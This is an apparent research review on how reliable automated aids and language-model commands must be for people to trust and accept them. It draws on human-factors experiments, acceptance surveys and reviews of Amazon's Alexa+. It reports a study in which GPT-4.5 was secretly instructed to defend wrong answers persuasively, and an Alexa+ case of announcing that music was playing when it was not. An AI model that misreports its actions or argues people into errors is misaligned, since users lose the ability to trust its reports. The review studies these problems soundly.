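Wickens and Dixon included only a narrow kind of experiment, so their results don't establish 70% as the minimum reliability for all automation. In these experiments, the aid gave advice and the participants made the decisions. They could see all the raw data that the aid used, so they could look at the bag themselves and overrule the alert. They had also seen the aid make mistakes in training, or at least knew that it would make some.

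A model-driven action usually takes effect before anyone has looked at it. The firm in the earlier example saves 0.50 dollars on each payment and loses an average of 34.50 dollars on each failure, so it would lose 9.85 dollars per payment with a model that was right 70% of the time. If the same model only suggested an amount next to the invoice, staff could compare the two and correct most errors with a quick look. The model might then be useful, although the checking would reduce the saving.

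The crossover also measures task performance, such as the number of conflicts found. It doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so a missed aircraft and a missed typing error count the same. A designer can conclude from it only that advice can be wrong fairly often and still help people who can check it.

### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable aids can affect people differently if one mostly gives false alarms and the other mostly misses problems. Psychologists therefore distinguish *compliance*, which is acting on an alert, from *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

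Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, studied trust in imperfect automation with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a button if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and another had a perfect aid that spoke a warning. Two more groups had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms.

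Students with either flawed aid steered worse than those with no aid. The aid that gave false alarms also made students worse at telling real gauge failures from normal readings. On a scale called d′, where 0 means guessing, students with that aid scored 2.04 and unaided students scored 3.03. Those whose aid missed failures scored 2.61, which was not clearly below the unaided score.

The students whose aid gave false alarms learned to doubt its warnings and accepted only 35% of the false ones. But they also kept checking the gauge when there was no warning, which made their steering worse. These checks were unnecessary, because that aid never failed to warn when it should have. False alarms had reduced both compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no warning).

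Perhaps the students could not tell how often the system was right when it gave no alarm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, made both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. A red or green cue before each image indicated whether to expect the digit, and the screen showed the right answer after each trial. Students trusted the red cues as much as before when the share of correct green cues fell from 95% to 75%. But when the share of correct red cues fell from 95% to 75%, they stopped relying on the green cues, although these were still right 90% of the time.

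This suggests that false warnings in an office can do harm beyond the time spent dismissing them. If a model flags suspicious invoices and most of its flags are wrong, staff may respond to the flags more slowly and also start checking the unflagged invoices, which would remove the reason for having the model.

Other experiments suggest that false alarms are not always worse than misses. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found that the two errors had separate effects, as the theory predicts. Misses drew people's eyes away from a surveillance task, while false alarms delayed their response to alerts. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a warning system for nearby aircraft. When it gave four false alarms for every miss, pilots responded less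 readily but flew better and judged conflicts more accurately than when the two errors were equally common. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found no sign that false alarms did more harm than misses in a simulated baggage search with an aid that was 95% reliable.

The experiments differ in how hard the raw data was to read and how many errors participants encountered. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students got 32 false alarms in 80 trials, far more than people would accept from an office program. A designer should therefore test false alarms and misses separately for the command in question. For an email filter, that means keeping one count of important emails it archives and another of junk it leaves in the inbox.

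### Better aids, more waste

People can perform better with an automated aid and still use it inefficiently. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) showed people images of blue and orange dots, 52% of them one color, and asked which color was more common. A 93% reliable aid also gave an answer. People did better with the aid than alone, but far worse than they could have done by combining the two judgments well. Their performance was closest to the two least efficient of seven models of how two judges might combine their views. One highly inefficient strategy the researchers considered was to toss a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed.

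Bartlett then set the aid's reliability at 60%, 85% or 96%. The 85% and 96% aids helped, but the 60% aid didn't. Yet people came closer to the best performance possible with their aid the less reliable it was. They tended to give aids too little weight, which matters less with a very poor aid because the best way to use it is to ignore it.

This habit does more harm as aids improve. Suppose someone working alone is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent of the aid's.

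| Aid's reliability | How often the aid is right when the two disagree | Accuracy lost by always keeping one's own answer, compared with following the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | None |
| 85% | 65% | 10 points |
| 96% | 89% | 21 points |

Bartlett presented the aid's judgment as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people remained highly inefficient at using it in every format. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also reports that people made much less efficient use of an accurate aid than pairs of human collaborators made of each other. The students tested by Wiczorek and colleagues would have done better in every condition by obeying the cues without looking at the images.

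Adding a human reviewer may therefore not make a model safer. If the model is right far more often than the reviewer and both look at the same evidence, many of the reviewer's corrections will introduce errors. The reviewer helps if they know something the model doesn't, such as that a supplier changed banks last week. Participants in the dot experiments had no such knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about reviewers who do.

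### Errors on easy tasks and algorithm aversion

Wickens and Colcombe mention that the obviousness of an aid's errors, as well as their frequency, influences whether people depend on it. In a 2006 experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, people searched for targets with an aid that missed either easy or difficult ones. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed it most.

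This is a particular problem for language models, because the tasks they fail at aren't always the ones people find hard. A user who asks for the kitchen light and gets the balcony light may conclude that the assistant can't be trusted with a complicated heating schedule either. That conclusion could be wrong, but the user has no better evidence. An assistant may therefore lose more users at the same failure rate if it fails on simple requests.

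Dietvorst and colleagues described a stronger version of this reaction in 2015 and called it algorithm aversion. After people had seen an algorithm make mistakes, they often chose a human forecaster over it, even when the algorithm was more accurate. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The results are compatible if people begin with high expectations of machines and lower them sharply after seeing an error.

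Recent work on language models supports the high starting point for trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an adviser and answer again. In the fourth experiment, people accepted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the gap partly reflects how well each adviser argued as well as how people feel about machines. When advisers had been right in earlier conversations, acceptance also increased more for the language model than for the humans.

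*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human one. They seemed to think that AI systems are inflexible and can't learn from mistakes. If this holds in an office, a model that misfiles emails could make people reluctant to use a well-tested model that books meeting rooms.

People may also be slow to regain lost trust. In experiments with automation that improved over time, people who had started with a poor version had trouble trusting the better one. This is an argument against releasing an unreliable command early and improving it later, because some people who try it will go back to the button permanently.

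### Complacency

High reliability causes the opposite problem, which psychologists call complacency. People who have seen an aid succeed many times tend to stop checking it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people more often followed an aid's signals without checking them when the signals were more likely to be right, and more often verified them when the aid performed worse.

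Reduced checking is sometimes sensible. In Schuler's experiments, people had to steer while looking for threats, and they deliberately accepted a few more detection errors so they could pay more attention to steering. Checking every action of a command that works 99.9% of the time is probably wasted effort. Reduced checking becomes harmful when errors have serious consequences, or when the aid gets worse and nobody notices.

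Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which volunteers monitored flight instruments, some with the help of a computer. When the computer failed to mention an event, the people using it did much worse than those with only the instruments, who missed 3% of the same events. They did worse still when it gave wrong information, though in both cases they had the correct readings in front of them. Rein and colleagues list the aid as 88% reliable, well above either crossover, but the comparison they could use showed no benefit over working unaided.

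*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which the quality of chess advice dropped partway through. Participants' performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered. The experiment recorded only ten decisions after the change, so performance might have recovered further. Still, if each decision were a payment, ten bad ones in a row would be expensive.

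Telling people to be more suspicious is an incomplete solution. In art judgments that Liu also analyzed, the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. In a logic task, a tutorial made people better at assessing their own performance but didn't improve their results on the difficult cases. An approval prompt depends on the same vigilance, so these results give reason to doubt that it will catch most errors.

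Differences between the tasks may explain why people are complacent in some experiments but give good aids too little weight in others. People judging dots have nothing else to do and form an opinion about every image, so they are tempted to overrule the aid. Those flying a simulated aircraft have other work, so it is convenient to leave the monitoring to the aid. Someone using a model to file email while writing a report is more like the pilot, so missing the model's errors is a greater danger than overruling it when it is right.

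### How much the automation does

Automation can do some or all of the work of collecting information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A medical system, for instance, might draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run an infusion pump. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems that did more of this work with systems that did less.

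The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by how much each one did, and ranked people's results too. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Result | Correlation with more automation | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
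| Workload that people report | −0.24 | 12 |
| Awareness of what is going on | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation helped people in routine work but made them worse at taking over when the automation stopped. It also tended to reduce their workload, though two experiments found a strong increase.

The trade-off was sharpest between systems that analyze information and systems that also choose the action. In the experiments that compared these, the correlations strengthened to 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for working by hand after a breakdown. The second figure appears to come from only two experiments, because the others have no results for a breakdown. Still, a plausible explanation is that people have to understand the situation to choose an action themselves, but not to watch a system choose it.

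For a designer, this boundary falls between a model that interprets a command and one that chooses what to do. Someone who says "kill the kitchen light" has already chosen the action, while someone who says "get the house ready for the night" leaves the choice to the model and may not know afterwards which doors should be locked. The second request saves many more steps, but a failure is also more serious because the user is less prepared to finish the job.

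The experiments measured complete breakdowns, in which people knew they had to take over. Language models more often continue and produce a wrong result, as the agents in APIFlow-Bench did. The user then has to notice the failure before any skill at working by hand can help.

### How much decline people notice

A model can also become less reliable without any visible change, for instance after an update or when users start sending it different kinds of requests. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how large such a decline must be before people report it.

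Sixty participants checked smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They first learned how good the aid was, usually over 60 screens, when it was right either 75% or 90% of the time. They then inspected 100 more while its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and pressed a button if they thought it had become worse. Each person went through 12 such rounds. The published model of the results gives these chances that a typical participant has reported a decline:

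| Starting reliability | Actual decline | Reported within 20 screens | Reported within 100 screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 94% |

Even when the aid's error rate doubled, from 10% to 20%, only about one person in seven had reported the change after 20 screens, though nearly everyone noticed it within 100. People who had started with the better aid found the smaller decline harder to notice, and Tan and colleagues suggest that they dismissed early errors as bad luck. But people who had started with the worse aid also made many more false reports, so they seemed more alert partly because they were quicker to report a decline.

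Office users would probably do worse than the participants, who knew that a decline was possible, had the job of watching for it and checked every screen. Interface commands also need to be much more reliable than 90%, so even a decline would produce very few errors to notice. If a command's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, it still has a 40% chance of failing no more than once in its next 100 uses. Only the supplier, which can see the results of many users, could detect such a change quickly.

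People often make the reverse mistake with language models, perceiving a decline that hasn't happened. Users of almost every popular assistant have complained that it "got dumber". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed, and traced the apparent decline to rising standards. Complaints, or a lack of them, are therefore poor evidence of whether a model has got worse. A supplier needs to rerun a fixed set of requests to find out.

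The wording of a model's answers may not reveal a drop in accuracy either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over 100 turns of a conversation. Over the same turns, a score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a score for their coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A user who judged the answers by how stable and coherent they seemed would have missed the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

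### Language models as advisers

The older experiments used aids that gave an alert or a yes-or-no answer. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer, which could help people spot a mistake or persuade them to accept one. Jones and colleagues tested this by secretly instructing GPT-4.5 to defend the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others. Students working on their own got only about half of the questions right.

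In the first experiment, 123 students had five conversations each and saw the correct answer after every one. When the model disagreed with them, the share of students it persuaded rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth if it was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question that each student was unsure of, and 61% still accepted the answer of a model that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

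Students learned which model to trust only when they saw the correct answers. Across the experiments, people who received this feedback followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Those who didn't receive it followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Explanations didn't make up for the missing feedback. In the first experiment, the model was about as persuasive on the last question when it was wrong as when it was right.

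These conditions were harsher than ordinary use, since the model's answers were meant to mislead people on questions they found difficult. Unintended mistakes might come with more signs of doubt. But the older experiments also found that feedback matters, and interface commands differ fairly clearly in how much they provide. A person who asks for the kitchen light sees the result at once and can learn within a week which requests work, while a person who asks for a summary of a long contract sees only the summary and may never find out that it left out a clause.

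Records of real conversations suggest that such silent failures are common. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that in 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no open sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed the failure and left, so the figure is an upper limit on how many were deceived, and a supplier that counts complaints cannot tell those who left from those who were deceived.

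## User studies and surveys of how much error people accept

An aid can improve people's results and still annoy them enough that they stop using it, so researchers have also asked people how much error they would accept. Some early answers come from handwriting recognition, which replaced an exact action with a guess, much as language models do now. Pressing the G key types a g every time, but a recognizer has to infer from a pen stroke whether the writer meant g or s.

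### Handwriting and the 97% figure

In 1994 LaLomia found that people would accept about 3% of characters being wrong before they considered handwriting recognition too much trouble, according to MacKenzie and Chang's *A Performance Comparison of Two Handwriting Recognizers* (1999). MacKenzie and Zhang's *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti* (1997) calls the same result "some evidence" that accuracy must reach 97%. *Comparing Human and Machine Recognition of Children's Touchscreen Stroke Gestures* (Shaw, Ruiz and Anthony, 2017) presents it as showing that adults said they were satisfied at 97%, and cites a similar study in which children aged 7 and 8 were satisfied at 91%. The accuracy that satisfies people may be higher than the lowest they would tolerate, so a single number makes the threshold look more exact than it is.

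The 3% error rate applies to single characters, so it allows frequent errors. If errors are independent, about one five-letter word in seven will contain an error. MacKenzie and Chang's participants printed about 17 words a minute, so a 3% error rate would mean two or three errors a minute. A wrong letter usually takes a moment to rewrite, so 97% accuracy can't serve as a target for commands with more serious failures.

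People may be no more than 97% accurate at reading isolated printed characters. MacKenzie and Chang cite an experiment in which the best recognition rate, 96.8%, equaled that of people reading the same kind of characters. Shaw and colleagues asked 131 online workers to identify 2,600 letters, numbers and shapes drawn by 26 children. The workers' majority answers were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a popular recognition algorithm. For drawings by five-year-olds, the workers' accuracy fell to 74.6%, below the 91% that satisfied slightly older children. An unclear request to a language model can be similarly hard to interpret, and even a better model would have to ask what the user meant.

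MacKenzie and Chang also ran their own test, in which 32 people copied short phrases using two commercial recognizers. Each recognizer had one setting for lowercase letters only and another that also allowed capitals. Accuracy ranged from 87% to about 94%, so none of the four combinations reached LaLomia's threshold. Participants' average rankings broadly followed measured accuracy, which suggests people notice differences of a few percentage points when errors are this common.

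When capitals were allowed, Microsoft's recognizer read a lowercase l as a capital I more than 95% of the time, and many participants complained. The error was highly predictable, but l is too common to avoid. The researchers had told participants to ignore mistakes and keep writing, so the complaints reflect only irritation at the errors and not time spent correcting them.

Predictable rules helped more when people could adapt to them. Graffiti, a recognizer for early handheld computers, required users to write each letter in a single prescribed stroke. MacKenzie and Zhang had 25 people write the alphabet five times after studying a chart of the strokes for one minute. Accuracy, weighted by how common each letter is in English, was 86%. It rose to 97% after five minutes of practice and was still 97% a week later. In MacKenzie and Chang's test, where people printed normally, accuracy hardly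 changed over an hour. MacKenzie and Zhang didn't ask whether people found Graffiti acceptable, but their results show that users can raise accuracy themselves if the rules are few and stable.

Tolerance also depended on what people were writing. MacKenzie and Chang report that Frankish, Hull and Morgan (1995) found people more willing to accept poor recognition for a diary entry than for a fax. This is probably because people reading their own diary can guess what a garbled word should be, while the recipient of a fax may not be able to.

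### Accuracy and predictability in a changing toolbar

Accuracy and predictability often improve together, which makes it hard to tell which one users care about. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied them separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They showed 23 experienced computer users a picture of a button and asked them to click it in a modified version of Microsoft Word. The button was always in its usual menu, but an extra eight-button toolbar, whose contents changed during the task, sometimes offered a shortcut.

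The toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable version, it displayed the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants worked out. In the other version, its contents changed at random. Each participant tried all four combinations, with 60 buttons to find in each. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average result | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Predictable |
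|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 197 seconds | 177 seconds | 186 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| "Useful" | 3.55 | 4.77 | 4.07 | 4.25 |
| "Frustrating" | 3.86 | 2.64 | 3.39 | 3.11 |
| "In control" | 3.80 | 4.66 | 3.73 | 4.73 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help | 2.60 | 3.44 | 2.30 | 3.74 |

Higher accuracy made people faster and increased their use of the toolbar, while predictability had no significant effect on either. Both accuracy and predictability improved overall satisfaction and made people feel more in control. Accuracy also made the toolbar seem more useful and less frustrating, and predictability helped people know when it would contain what they needed.

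At 50% accuracy, people used the shortcut for about 35% of all the buttons they had to find (0.50 × 0.71). At 70% accuracy, they used it for about 60% (0.70 × 0.86). Successful use rose by 25 points, more than the 20-point gain in accuracy, because people also became less likely to overlook a shortcut that was there. Eye tracking of a smaller group also showed more attention to the changing toolbar when it was more accurate. After seeing the next target, people looked there first 79% of the time, compared with 66% when it was less accurate.

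Gajos and colleagues also compared the predictable toolbar at 50% accuracy with the random one at 70%. People finished faster with the random toolbar and found it more useful and less frustrating. That seems to favor an accurate but unpredictable model over a simple rule, but when the toolbar failed, people wasted only a glance. It never clicked anything for them, and every button did what its picture indicated. A language model given a command might take the wrong action rather than just leave out a shortcut, so unpredictability could matter much more.

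### A survey that weighs two kinds of error

Building several versions of a product to compare them is expensive. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) introduced a survey for estimating, before a system is built, how people will judge its accuracy. Respondents read a description of an application and then imagine using it with various error rates.

One application was a monitor that identifies which household appliances are using electricity. A typical scenario described ten uses of a clothes dryer over three months. The monitor reported eight correctly and attributed the other two to a different appliance. It also twice reported the dryer when something else was running. The survey gave counts rather than percentages because earlier research suggested that people reason better with counts. Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether the accuracy was acceptable, whether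 the system would be useful, and whether they would start using it within six months.

The scenarios varied two quantities:

precision P = correct reports / all reports

recall R = correct reports / all real events

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. Each quantity took four values (50%, 66%, 83% and 100%), giving 16 scenarios per application. The researchers then fitted a weighted average of the two to people's answers:

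M = P^α × R^(1−α)

The weight α runs from 0, where people care only about missed events, to 1, where they care only about false reports. When M rose by 0.01, the odds that someone found the accuracy acceptable typically rose by about 20%. So if half of the respondents accept a system with an M of 0.80, about 71% should accept one with an M of 0.85.

Fifty people took part in the first study, though 14 didn't finish. It included two burglar alarms that recognized strangers in the same way. One sent the owner a text message, and the other called the police. For the text-message alarm, the estimated α was 0.36, so people cared more about missed burglars than false alarms. For the police alarm, it was 0.53. The table uses these weights to compare two imaginary detectors:

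| Response to a stranger | Catches every burglar, but half its alerts are false | Misses half of all burglars, but gives no false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | M = 0.78 | M = 0.64 |
| Call to the police | M = 0.69 | M = 0.72 |

The first detector is clearly better for sending texts, while the second is slightly better for calling the police. The software would make the same mistakes in both cases, but a false alarm by text leads the owner to check the phone, while a false call to the police leads to a police visit. A designer can thus make an imperfect model more acceptable by changing what happens after it makes a guess.

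The weights are rough estimates. Half of the participants rated the text-message alarm alongside the police alarm and gave it an α of 0.42. The other half rated it alongside the electricity monitor and a program for locating coworkers, and gave it 0.30. These two values are uncertain enough to be consistent with each other, but they differ by about as much as the values for the text-message and police alarms in the first group. People may judge an error partly by comparing it with the other errors in the survey.

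The scenarios are also too coarse for most interface commands. None falls between 83% and 100%, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would accept a 1% failure rate but reject 5%. Describing a 1% failure rate in whole numbers takes at least 100 uses, and few people can picture using a dryer that many times.

### A scheduling assistant that was wrong half the time

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett let people experience the errors instead of imagining them. Their assistant, which resembled Horvitz's LookOut, highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to request a meeting. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to a calendar.

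People in a preliminary test expected about 75% accuracy, so the researchers deliberately set it at 50% to disappoint them. In the main study, each person handled 20 emails with one of two versions. Both versions made ten mistakes, but of different kinds:

| | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False highlights ("Yesterday's meeting was good") | 8 | 2 |
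| Missed requests ("How about lunch? Maybe 1:30?") | 2 | 8 |

The researchers recruited 400 people and kept the 325 who passed attention checks. Users of the eager version estimated its accuracy at 71% on average and gave it an acceptance score of 5.65 out of 7, while users of the cautious version estimated 58% and gave it 5.12. The researchers had expected the cautious version to do better, in line with a common belief among designers that false alarms annoy users more than missed opportunities.

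Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the difference to how much work it takes to recover from each kind of error. Users can ignore a false highlight, but after a missed request they must read the email more carefully and enter the date and time by hand. Suppose a false highlight wastes 2 seconds and a missed request wastes 20. The eager version would then waste 56 seconds over the 20 emails and the cautious version 164, although both were equally accurate.

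Two features of the study design make the size of the effect uncertain. By the counts above, users of the eager version received 7 meeting requests and users of the cautious version received 13, so the cautious group also had more meetings to schedule. The accuracy scale ran from never to always detecting meetings correctly, and some participants may have taken it to mean the share of requests found. That share was 71% for the eager version, equal to its users' average estimate, and 38% for the cautious version.

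The study also tested whether a short introduction could prepare people for the errors. Some participants saw a gauge showing the assistant's accuracy as 50%. Others saw examples of sentences it would and wouldn't highlight, or a slider for choosing between more false highlights and more missed requests.

In an earlier study with 116 usable responses, the gauge lowered people's expectations only to 68%, compared with 79% among those who hadn't seen it. Stating a failure rate evidently doesn't replace what people already believe. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

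In the main study, users of the cautious version who had seen one of the three introductions gave it an acceptance score of 5.23, versus 4.56 from those who had seen none. The introductions made no significant difference for the eager version, which roughly met expectations without them. The slider had the clearest effect, though only 18 users of the cautious version saw it alone. It apparently gave them a feeling of control but little actual control, because the researchers had already assigned each person a version.

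People spent an average of 15 seconds on the introductions, which had no significant effect on how quickly or accurately they handled the emails. So acceptance rose by two-thirds of a point although the assistant was no more useful. When users accept a 10% failure rate, their acceptance depends on the introduction as well as the command. An honest introduction is still worthwhile because it can stop people from abandoning a command that saves them time. But it can't change the point at which errors outweigh the time saved, and a survey taken after a persuasive introduction could make a harmful command look acceptable.

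### What makes an error tolerable

The effort needed to fix an error explains much of the variation in these studies. It explains why people prefer false highlights to missed requests, and probably why they are more patient with a diary than with a fax. Kay and colleagues suggest another case, in which the consequences of a sensor's mistakes depend on how it is used. An electricity monitor that sometimes confuses appliances can still identify the expensive ones on a bill. But if a parent uses it to enforce a limit on television, a few false reports could start a family argument.

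The number of errors in a sitting also matters. MacKenzie and Chang's participants were confident about using handwriting recognition for simple jobs such as filling in forms, but not for writing whole documents. At 93% accuracy, a 50-character form would contain three or four errors, while a 2,000-character letter would contain about 140. Similarly, people might welcome a model for renaming one file but reject it for renaming a folder of 500.

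People are also less patient with errors when they have a good alternative. *Whither the Pen-Based Interface?*, by Briggs, Dennis and colleagues, reports six experiments in which people readily accepted a pen for pointing and for moving around in software. The results suggested that handwriting recognition was unlikely to be widely accepted as a replacement for the keyboard in general computing. A courier standing in a doorway, where a keyboard is impractical, might judge the same recognizer differently. The alternative to a model-driven command is usually the old button, and removing that button would force people to use the command without making its errors more acceptable.

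People who notice an error can repair the damage, but they also think less of the system. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example of a movie recommender. Users see every bad film it suggests but never learn about the good ones it leaves out, so they may prefer a recommender that makes many mistakes they can't see. Designers therefore shouldn't treat people's tolerance of unseen errors as evidence that those errors are harmless.

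The last feature is whether the user knows the right answer. Everyone in these experiments could recognize a letter, a button or an invitation to lunch. People who ask a language model about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell whether the reply is right, so they may tolerate far more error than they should, as many of Jones and colleagues' students did. So a threshold from a handwriting study has little bearing on how many mistakes people would accept in a legal summary if they could see them all.

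### Stated tolerance and actual use

Kay and colleagues tested their survey against opinions of real products. They asked 22 people to rate the past month's and past year's rain forecasts from the weather apps and websites they used in Seattle. Each person then rated hypothetical levels of accuracy for one of those services. The researchers had records of the services' predictions, so they could compare ratings of real and hypothetical forecasts of equal accuracy.

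People were more lenient toward the real forecasts than toward the imaginary ones, and less sensitive to differences in their accuracy. One possible reason is that anyone who found a service intolerable had already switched to another. Another is that people rarely count the wet days that came without a warning, whereas the survey showed them the number. Ratings of accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of 0.98 in the imaginary scenarios but only 0.37 for the real services, probably because convenience and layout also matter.

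With a correction for this leniency, the survey predicted people's ratings of real services to within 0.93 points on average on a seven-point scale. But guessing the middle rating every time would have been off by only 1.09 points, because nearly everyone found their service acceptable. The survey is therefore better for comparing how much people mind different errors than for setting the exact failure rate at which they would leave. Its results gave slightly more weight to missed rain than to false warnings, which agrees with the 88% of participants who said separately that missed rain was worse.

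The weather study compared one set of opinions with another, whereas Gajos and colleagues also recorded what people did. Their participants felt more in control when the toolbar was predictable but didn't use it more. A designer with only the ratings would have expected more use. The experiment took less than an hour, though, and people who dislike feeling out of control might give up on an unpredictable toolbar after a week.

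The amount of error people say they will tolerate can also change while a system stays the same, as it did in the votes on unchanged language models. People may accept a command's failure rate when the command is new but be disappointed by the same rate a year later, after they have used better commands.

Actual use is also imperfect evidence, because people may keep using a command when they haven't noticed its errors or have no other way to do the job. Gajos and colleagues avoid some of this by counting only the occasions when the toolbar would have helped and the original menu was also available. A software company could similarly leave the old button in place and record how often people return to it after the model fails. If most people go back to the button after one mistake and keep using it, the failure rate is too high for them, even if they said in the survey that it was acceptable.

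## Products that replaced fixed commands with a language model

Since March 2025, Amazon has been replacing Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers, with Alexa+, which uses language models to interpret requests. Customers who dislike Alexa+ can switch back to the old assistant. A New York Times columnist and a German technology writer both did. A Consumer Reports reviewer who had been giving up on Alexa liked Alexa+ enough to keep using it.

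### The assistant Amazon replaced

Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, described the old Alexa to the columnist Kevin Roose as a complicated web of fixed rules. Programmers had to build each function separately, whether it set a timer, played a song on Spotify or turned off a lamp. Roose drew on the interview for a 2025 review, which also ran in The Star as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?*

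Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, calls such assistants "template matchers" in *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox. After "play radio", for example, the software looks for a station name.

This suited people who knew the right phrases. Rausch said that many longtime users had learned to "speak Alexa". Roose had used Alexa for more than a decade, mostly for music, timers and the weather, and had canceled alarms hundreds of times without a problem.

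By November 2024, users increasingly complained that the old Alexa didn't understand requests as accurately as it once had, according to Fortune (2024). The reviewer in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* had found it so unreliable that he began moving his smart home to other systems. His five-year-old son had more trouble with it, because his "ums", pauses and repeated words regularly confused it. Alexa+ therefore had to beat a fixed system that also made mistakes, and made them much more often with some speakers than with others.

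### How Amazon combined rules with language models

Amazon demonstrated a conversational Alexa in September 2023. Dave Limp, then head of the devices division, had it write a message reminding friends to watch a football game. The company promised a free preview soon (Fortune, 2024), but customers waited another year and a half.

Rausch told Roose that the main difficulty was how differently the two kinds of system work. A language model is "stochastic", which made Alexa more creative but less reliable. The new assistant was also slow, taking more than 30 seconds to play a song in an early internal demonstration. It also talked too much, and might answer a request for a ten-minute kitchen timer with a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers.

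Amazon spent several years combining more than 70 models, some its own and some from other companies, with software that sends each request to the most suitable one. According to Tuohy's *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it’s not yet smart enough*, the models interpret the user's words and hand the request to ordinary software, which controls devices such as lights. Rausch wanted new ways of speaking to lead to "predictable outcomes".

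Replacing fixed commands with a language model adds a step that can fail. The old Alexa only had to recognize a keyword, but Riedl explains that the model has to write a function call, a line of code that names the action and its values, with exactly the right syntax.

### Wrong meaning, wrong call, wrong report

Reviewers describe failures at three different points:

| Where it failed | Request | Result |
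|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Set a lamp to a certain brightness | Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating |
| Device call | Run the bathroom fan for 15 minutes | The fan came on and never went off |
| Report | Play music from Spotify | Alexa+ announced that Spotify was playing, but nothing was |

The lamp example comes from mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) ("I tested Alexa+ and switched it off in annoyance after a week"). Martin Thalberg, who wrote the review, also found that Alexa+ mixed up rooms and device groups or no longer recognized them. He preferred the old Alexa's plain admission that it didn't know how to help. The Consumer Reports reviewer's son had found that kind of answer frustrating.

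The old Alexa had always understood the request about Tuohy's fan. Alexa+ sometimes replied that it needed to create a routine, a stored sequence of actions, and then didn't run it. At other times it said "Sure", turned the fan on and left it on. Its responses were inconsistent across about a dozen attempts. Tuohy suspected that the model sometimes translated the request wrongly, or that the fan's control software lacked a function the model needed.

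When Alexa+ tried to order an Uber for a Consumer Reports reviewer, it got both the pickup address and the destination wrong. It gave his correct home address when he asked for it, so it had the right information but didn't use it in the order.

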